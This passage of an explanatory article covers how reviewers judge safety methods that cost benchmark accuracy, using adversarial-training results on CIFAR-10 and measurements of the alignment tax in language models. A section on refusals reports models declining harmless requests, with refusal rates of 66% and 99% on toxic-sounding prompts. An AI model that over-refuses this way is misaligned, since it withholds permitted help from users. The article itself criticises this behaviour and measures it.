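# How peer reviewers treat safety methods that lower benchmark accuracy

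## What does it mean for a safety method to cost accuracy?

Researchers have many methods for making machine-learning models safer. Some train an image classifier to withstand pictures that an attacker has altered. Others train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, or to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Many of these methods also lower the model's results on benchmarks, the standard tests the field uses to rank its work. When a paper proposes such a method, peer reviewers have to decide whether the loss counts against the paper, and how heavily.

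A reviewer might be given a paper whose classifier still gets half of its answers right under an attack that leaves an ordinary classifier with none. Without an attack, it gets 87% right and the ordinary classifier gets 95%. She can't judge the result from the eight-point drop alone. She also needs to know how accurate other methods are at the same level of protection, what other drawbacks the method has, and how likely anyone is to attack the classifier once it is in use. She probably has about three weeks to review this paper and three others.

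### How a conference decides

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, is the easiest to study because it posts its reviews online, including those of rejected papers. According to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), the review process takes three to four months and is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names.

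Each reviewer lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, recommends acceptance or rejection, and gives a score. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) reports that scores at ICLR 2026 had to be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The authors then reply in a rebuttal. They can correct misreadings, add experiments and revise the text, and reviewers can change their scores in response. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, leads the discussion and recommends a decision, then summarizes the reviews and explains the decision in a meta-review. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* advise listing each point that reviewers raised, how the authors answered it, and whether it deserved weight. Senior area chairs then check that area chairs apply the same standard, and program chairs settle the hardest cases.

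Reviewer scores strongly influence whether a paper is accepted, though they do not bind the area chair. ICLR has said that "the reviewer scores are not the only metric". *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) used 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 to find the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. The chance was roughly 12% half a standard deviation below that average and 86% half a standard deviation above it. With four reviewers, one who gives a 4 instead of a 6 lowers the average by half a point. One reviewer's view of a loss of eight points of accuracy can therefore matter a good deal for a paper near the threshold.

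The size of ICLR makes a considered view hard to reach. In its retrospective on the year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each. Its fact sheet lists 1,634 area chairs, or one for about every twelve submissions. Of the 19,525 valid submissions, 13,763 received a decision after withdrawals and procedural rejections, and ICLR accepted 5,355. The acceptance rate ICLR gives, 27.4%, is a share of all valid submissions. Among papers that received a decision, the rate is 38.9%.

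*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that ICLR does not re-run benchmark submissions, so reviewers work from the numbers that authors report. A table of scores with the best one in bold is about the only part of a paper that a tired reader can judge in a minute, so it is tempting to judge the whole paper by it. ICLR tells reviewers in its guide not to reject a paper merely because its results fall short of the best published ones.

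Partway through the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer where the discussion would have led. The recorded scores for 2026 therefore do not show which reviewers the rebuttals persuaded, though the organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

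NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is trying out a short meta-review that area chairs are asked to write before the rebuttal, telling authors which concerns are critical and which they can ignore (*Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026). An area chair could use it to say whether a drop in accuracy is a serious objection or whether the real problem is a missing comparison.

### What the scores measure

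A *headline score* is the single benchmark number by which people usually rank a paper or model. For an image classifier, it is normally the percentage of test pictures the classifier labels correctly. The *state of the art* is the best published score on a benchmark at a given time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares attack-resistant classifiers with ordinary ones, reports a state of the art of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten categories.

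An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model fail. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat "truck" after changes that a person wouldn't notice. *Adversarial training*, the most common defence, means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to withstand them. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. A classifier that labels 8,700 of 10,000 unaltered photographs correctly has a clean accuracy of 87%. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit. If the same classifier labels 5,000 of the photographs correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is 50%.

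The limit is part of the result. A common one for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for the test inputs, $y_i$ for their correct labels, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. Then

$$\text{clean}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{robust}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

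The bracket equals 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an input counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the input unchanged is permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs.

Researchers can't try every permitted change to an input, so they run an attack program, such as the widely used AutoAttack, which combines four methods, and report the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find changes that this one missed. Definitions of robustness also vary. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) counts an input as robust if no permitted change alters the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong, so a classifier that gives every input the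 same answer counts as perfectly robust.

A loss in accuracy is the difference between two models' accuracies, and papers often report only one of them. Bunzel writes the gap as $\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_m - r$, where $a_m$ is the clean accuracy of the robust model and $r$ is that of an ordinary reference model. He points out that a reader who sees only "84%" cannot tell a loss of two points from a loss of ten. The gap depends heavily on the reference, which might be the best published classifier, the best from the same year, or one with the same architecture (internal design) and ordinary training. Only the last comes close to isolating the effect of the defence, because the best published model may also owe its lead to a better design.

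For language models the usual word is *alignment tax*: the capability lost when developers train a model to be helpful, honest or harmless. Those three adjectives come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, who used them to define what an aligned assistant is. If a model solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems before such training and 55 after it, the tax on that test is five points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the general form,

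$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model before and after safety training. A negative value would mean that the model improved. Some papers use the name "safety tax" and define it more narrowly. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) it covers only reasoning performance, measured against a model that its developers had already trained to reason, and it is zero whenever that performance does not fall. Two papers can thus report very different taxes for similar methods simply because they subtract from different starting points or use different tests.

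*Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program that a model may refuse because it contains the words "how to kill". *Abstention* means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, as when a user asks for an obscure chemist's birthday and the model replies that it does not have the date. Over-refusal is always a fault, but abstention can be what the user needs. A benchmark that counts only correct answers still scores it zero, the same as a wrong date.

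### Three classifiers

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the reviewer's difficulty. Classifier A had ordinary training, while B and C each had some form of adversarial training. The last two columns are for cases where an attacker alters only a certain share of the inputs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Overall, 5% of inputs attacked | Overall, 30% of inputs attacked |
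|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0 | 90.3 | 66.5 |
| B | 87 | 50 | 85.2 | 75.9 |
| C | 85 | 48 | 83.2 | 73.9 |

B *dominates* C, meaning that C is no better than B on any measure and worse on at least one. C scores two points lower than B whatever the share of attacked inputs. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to pick C.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A wins by eight points on clean inputs and B by fifty on attacked ones. A ranks first by clean accuracy and last by robust accuracy. Averaging the two scores equally hides the choice between them, because it amounts to assuming that an attacker alters half of all inputs. If $p$ is the share of inputs attacked, A gets $95(1-p)$ per cent right overall and B gets $87(1-p)+50p$. The two are equal when $p$ is $8/58$, or about 14%. A makes fewer mistakes when $p$ is lower than that, and B does when it is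 higher. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be if attackers choose the ones that benefit them most. We can't tell from the benchmark results what $p$ will be for a spam filter or a photo album.

An *operating point* is one setting of a method, with the safety and the accuracy it gives. Many defences have a parameter that trades one for the other, and each value of that parameter gives a separate operating point. A and B together form the *trade-off frontier*, the set of operating points that no other available point dominates. A new method can move the frontier by making new points available. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, credits extra unlabelled data with pushing it outward.

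So a reviewer who objects that B scores below A has observed a tradeoff, while one who objects that C scores below B has found a defect. A review might state either objection as "the method loses accuracy compared with existing work."

### Lost accuracy, extra computation and unanswered requests

Papers and reviews often use "cost" for three things that need separate measurement.

The most obvious drawback a safety method can have is lower accuracy, meaning that the model attempts the task but gets more answers wrong. The higher error rate persists whenever the model is used, and it affects the people who rely on the answers.

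A safety method can add computation without making any answer worse. Adversarial training constructs attacks on the training inputs as it goes, and a ten-step attack makes each round of training take roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. That extra computation is limited to training, whereas defences that clean up each input before it reaches the classifier add computation to every prediction. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates such expenses from lost performance. He counts computing, researchers' time and payment for human feedback as a development tax, and delay before release as a separate tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces capability little.

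Refused and unanswered requests are the easiest cost to overlook, because both general-knowledge and safety scores can miss them. A general-knowledge benchmark contains few questions that sound dangerous, so an overcautious model may lose nothing on it. A model that refuses everything gets the best score on a safety test that counts harmful answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defended models that complied with harmful requests at similar rates. On 1,000 harmless requests that sound toxic, the model defended with the paper's own method refused 66% and the model defended with the rival method refused 99%, against 53% for the model before either defence. The safety score alone would not have revealed this difference. The requests were picked because widely used models tend to refuse them, so the percentages are little guide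 to everyday use. They do show why *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together.

Measuring training time separately from accuracy can also change which methods count as dominated. Suppose that B needs two weeks of training and C needs one day. C is still two points worse than B on both clean and robust accuracy, but B no longer dominates it when training time is a third measure, and a laboratory with a small budget might sensibly choose C. A reviewer who calls C inferior is right only if her comparison includes everything C was meant to save.

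## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy, and by how much?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network labels the training images well. Adversarial training adjusts them until it labels the most damaging permitted version of each image well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form on which most later work builds:

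$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for an altered version of the image within the limit $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the altered image with the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep even this loss low.

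"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported the first strong results for adversarial training. With ordinary training, its network labelled 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With adversarial training, the network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, a drop of about eight points, and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested.

### One training step

The training program approximates the inner maximum with a method called *projected gradient descent* (PGD). If one colour value in an image is 120 on the scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 lets it range from 112 to 128. PGD starts with a random change inside the limit, perhaps moving the value to 123. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and moves each value by 2 in that direction. If the example value goes up at every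 step, it reaches 125, then 127, then 129, which is outside the limit, so PGD sets it back to 128.

After seven such steps, the program computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. It then takes the next batch of images and attacks the updated network from a new random start.

PGD can miss the worst change to an image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on a handful of test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that one run does nearly as well as many. Networks trained on an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single large step withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

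Accuracy also depended on the size of the network. When trained against PGD attacks, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. To withstand attacks, a network has to keep its decision boundary, the border between one answer and another, away from every image. This requires a more complicated boundary, and a small network loses accuracy in forming it.

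The loss also grows with the attacker's limit. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a narrower network that had a clean accuracy of 92.2% after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.6% with a limit of 2, 86.5% with a limit of 4 and 79.6% with a limit of 8. At the largest limit, training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images, rather than altered images alone, raised clean accuracy by five points but lowered robust accuracy by four.

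### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues also asked whether better training could ever remove the loss. They constructed an artificial task on which it can't. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

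Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the label and $\eta$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier can therefore ignore the strong feature and still be almost perfectly accurate.

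An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features, which was almost always right, then becomes almost always wrong. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign.

Suppose that $p=0.95$, so the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong in only 1% of cases, so it must follow the weak features at least four times out of five when the strong feature is wrong. But it can't distinguish a misleading strong feature from an attack, because the shifted weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, and the strong feature disagrees with them 95% of the time. The classifier follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases, so its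 robust accuracy is at most $0.95\times0.2=19\%$.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let $v$ be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the two kinds of evidence conflict, and $u$ the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. Its clean error is $pu+(1-p)v$. Against this attacker its accuracy is $pv+(1-p)u$. If the clean error is at most $\delta$ (here an error rate, not the attacker's change), then $v\le(\delta-pu)/(1-p)$, and substituting gives

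$$pv+(1-p)u\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta-\frac{2p-1}{1-p}\,u\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$, no matter how much data its developers have. The theorem assumes that the attacker can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$ and that $0.5 \le p < 1$. When $p = 0.95$, the cap on robust accuracy is 19% at a clean accuracy of 99%, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% cap.

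The theorem doesn't establish whether photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues found some resemblance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels above a certain level of correlation. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one easy pair of digits.

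### A dial between clean and robust accuracy

Mądry's objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up at a given attack limit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They first split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

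The *natural error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The *boundary error* $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across it. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under the 20-step attack, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%. Most of the images that it gets wrong under attack are ones that it labels correctly without an attack.

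Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network when its output on an altered image differs from its output on the original, whether or not the original output was correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ determines how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, ResNet-18:

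| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Each row shows the clean and robust accuracy at one weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by eighteen points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

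In an artificial example from the same paper, points lie along a line, and the correct label alternates between stretches of length $\varepsilon$. A perfectly accurate classifier has a boundary close enough to every point that an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, but attacks can't lower its accuracy further. As the weight increases, the best solution under TRADES moves from the accurate classifier to the constant one.

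TRADES also has higher clean and robust accuracy than the earlier method at a comparable setting. On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with a weight of 1 gives 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry's training under a 20-step attack. A weight of 6 gives 84.9% and 56.6%, so clean accuracy is lower than with Mądry's training but robust accuracy is considerably higher. A reviewer who saw only the results for a weight of 6 might conclude that TRADES lowers clean accuracy more than Mądry's training does, even though reducing the weight to 1 would give better results than Mądry's on both measures.

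The same comparison includes two regularisation methods that kept clean accuracy near 95%, but their robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 0.15% and 0%. A defence that doesn't lower clean accuracy is therefore worth testing to see whether it provides any robustness.

### Could a classifier be both accurate and robust?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, which NeurIPS published with its reviews, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the tradeoff comes from current training methods, not from the images. They start with the distance between classes. They measure the distance between two images as the largest difference between their corresponding colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit on the attacker's changes uses the same measure.

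If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than $r$. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, where a class includes every image that could belong to it. Changing an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so its label stays correct.

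Yang and colleagues then compared every training image with its nearest neighbour from another class. The table also gives the clean accuracy they measured with ordinary and with adversarial training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal photographs into broad categories such as dog and bird.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ limit | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
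|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 | 95.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 | 93.8 | 83.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 93.5 | 90.3 |

In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the attack limit, as the argument requires. Test images are at least that far from training images of other classes. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

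This is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because the two results start from different assumptions. In the theorem's artificial task, the same input can come from either class, since the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the random weak features can take any value. Yang and colleagues point out that their own separation condition fails in that task, and take the measurements as evidence that it holds for real images.

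I find the measurements less decisive than the proof because they concern images already in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on new images. A sample from the artificial task would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from that task. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, and the attacker's limit is only 0.06. When the images in a dataset are far apart, an attacker can't turn one into another with the opposite label, but a network may still be unable to learn from them how to label new images robustly.

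In the table, CIFAR-10 loses ten points of accuracy and SVHN loses four, even though CIFAR-10's classes are more than twice as far apart relative to the limit. This is another reason for caution, because if the distance between classes determined the loss, CIFAR-10 should lose less than SVHN.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training fails to find the accurate and robust classifier that may exist mainly because networks do much better on the images they trained on than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly, but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 44%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on the training set, but most of that robustness did not carry over to test images. With ordinary training, clean accuracy dropped by only six points from training to test images.

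They also measured how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, since a robust classifier's output must change very little around each image. The bound on this rate is called a *Lipschitz constant*. On CIFAR-10 it was about 426 for the ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with a weight of 6. Two methods that try to smooth the network in other ways reached only about 22% robust accuracy. But more smoothness did not always help, and clean accuracy sometimes fell as the constant fell.

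If poor generalisation causes the accuracy loss, methods that improve generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so a gap of 2.6 points remained. Poor generalisation therefore explains part of the loss, but dropout helped little on CIFAR-10, the dataset that researchers use most, where it added less than one point of clean accuracy and about two of robust accuracy.

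Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, today's best models may get their scores from features that an attacker can reverse. Robust training would remove those features and lower accuracy, without making the accurate and robust classifier any easier to find. For a reviewer, this matters more than whether the tradeoff is inevitable in principle, because proof that such a classifier exists would not identify a method that a paper's authors failed to use.

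### How large is the cost now?

Comparing results across years requires a common attack, because a weak attack overstates how robust a defence is. Zhang and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network is 56.6% accurate under PGD and 81.2% accurate under another well-known attack. The leaderboard RobustBench therefore tests all models with AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for its main CIFAR-10 table. According to the paper *RobustBench*, the leaderboard covers more than 120 models and accepts results from attacks that outside researchers design for particular defences.

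As of April 2026, a method called MeanSparse has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack of the leaderboard's leading entries, at 75.3%. It ranks second because a tailored attack lowered its accuracy to 73.1%.

The next table shows how much CIFAR-10 results have improved. The 2023 figures come from an earlier copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, and the last row is the top entry RobustBench listed in April 2026.

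| Method | Network | Added synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | Wide ResNet | None | 87.3 | 45.8 | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES, weight 1, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 88.64 | 49.14 | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES, weight 6, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92 | 56.61 | PGD, 20 steps |
| Better diffusion models, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | AutoAttack |
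| Scaling-law study, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack usually finds more errors than the attacks in the original papers, so the table probably understates the progress in robust accuracy. Natural error fell by half in seven years, from 12.7% to 6.3%, and boundary error fell from about 41% to 20%.

The cleanest evidence of how much better objectives contributed is the TRADES comparison on the same kind of network and the same data, where a weight of 1 raised both clean and robust accuracy by a point or two. Larger networks helped somewhat more. With a weight of 1, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 87.0% to 88.6% and robust accuracy from 44.7% to 49.1%. These gains are small compared with the jump between 2019 and 2023, when the leading entries added tens of millions of synthetic images and also used bigger networks.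 The leaderboard doesn't separate the effects of those two changes. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the recent advances to extra or generated data. They report that without it, advanced methods still typically lose more than ten points of clean accuracy, and the best robust accuracy has risen by only about one point a year since 2018.

Extra images can help even if nobody has labelled them. The second term of TRADES compares two outputs of the network, so it needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier first labels the extra images and the robust classifier then learns to reproduce those labels with and without an attack. Extra images do improve results, but generating and training on 300 million of them takes a lot of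 computation, and CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images. A method that trains on the original images alone shouldn't have to match such a result to count as progress. It is easy to make that unfair comparison on RobustBench, because its extra-data column marks the 2024 leader as using none and mentions the synthetic images only in a note.

The remaining loss of clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The 2024 leader is 1.5 points below the ordinary network of 2017 (95.2%) and 5.8 points below the state of the art that Bunzel reports (99.5%). I'd give the larger figure more weight for someone choosing a classifier to deploy, because that person could use the better ordinary model instead. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require giving the same large network ordinary training on the same synthetic images.

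The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only when the share of images that are attacked exceeds a threshold, and that threshold has fallen too. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, which is close to what experiments find, the threshold was about 15% for Mądry's two networks. It is about 7% for the 2024 leader against a classifier with 99.5% accuracy. By this measure the drawback of adversarial training has roughly halved, though 7% is still a high rate of attack for many uses.

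There has been less progress on harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs in a hundred categories, and the top entry in RobustBench's table for it has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy, even with 50 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, Tsipras and colleagues used the restricted version because adversarial training on the full dataset was much harder and took more computation. On that version, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about three points and raised robust accuracy from 8% to 82%. TRADES with a weight of 1 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points and reached 80% robust accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the categories are broad and the attack limit is about a sixth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, so I don't expect them to hold for all thousand ImageNet classes.

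Researchers still disagree about what causes the remaining loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that four training methods tend to fail on the same CIFAR-10 images, and that up to 40% of attacked images are misclassified by all four methods. They conclude that it is a mistake to force every altered image into the same class as the original. Their alternative gives the network a "dummy" copy of each class for difficult altered images, then converts dummy answers back to the original classes. This conversion happens outside the network, so a convincing test needs attacks that account for it.

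*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training images whose classification flips after only a tenth of the usual change. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and with a suitable attack strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to give up some accuracy without gaining any protection.

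The tradeoff also persists in ordinary research settings. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* takes a modern network pretrained on ImageNet and adapts it to CIFAR-10 with full adversarial training on a single graphics card. The result is 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, both slightly below Mądry's network. The paper aims to save memory rather than set a record, and updating only about 5% of the weights gave better robust accuracy than updating all of them. But a clean accuracy of around 85% is normal for a paper of this kind, which reviewers are more likely to see than one that uses 300 million synthetic images.

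## How much capability do language models lose when trained to be safe?

An image classifier has one main task, so its accuracy on unaltered images captures most of what it loses in adversarial training. A language model translates, writes code, solves equations and answers factual questions, and safety training can badly damage one of these abilities while leaving another intact. Published estimates of the alignment tax, the effect of safety training on capability, range from a slight gain to a loss of two-thirds of a model's average score on reasoning benchmarks.

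### The first measurements

Papers on the alignment tax usually trace it to the 2021 work of Askell and colleagues, whose main test of the tax used a prompt instead of safety training. They put the 4,600-word prompt before each test question and compared scores with and without it. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate.

On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt clearly lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

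In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 meant to follow instructions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that get a high predicted score, called the reward. This training lowered results on reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks. To limit the loss, the team mixed in further training on the kind of text that GPT-3 had originally learned from. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, nevertheless calls RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique".

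In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF reduced capability in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and increased it in larger ones. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes their suggestion that researchers may have needed models near the state of the art to learn the right lessons. This is a problem for academic work on the alignment tax, much of which uses smaller models.

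### Mixing the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied one such model, the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained it on chatbot conversations so that it would follow instructions, then ran RLHF with data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the next round of training used only the best answer. They measured the alignment tax from just before RLHF, so it excludes any ability the model lost while learning to follow instructions.

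As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and translation from French kept falling, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose and then fell. A researcher who stopped early and tested only commonsense questions would have reported a gain. The losses also differed in size. Across the methods and settings that Lin and colleagues plotted, reading-comprehension scores ranged from about 11 to 18 on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer, but commonsense accuracy varied by less than two points.

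The remedy that worked best was to average the two models. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the mixed model has weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

A weight that was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it is averaged to 0.3 when $\alpha$ is 0.25. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a complete model without further training, and measuring the reward and benchmark scores of several of these models traces a curve from the original model to the aligned one. Lin and colleagues compared this curve with the results of early stopping, penalising large changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. Keeping more ability meant losing some reward with every method, but averaging gave a better combination of the two than nearly all the others.

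An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), includes a test of the InstructGPT remedy. In its notation, the training objective becomes

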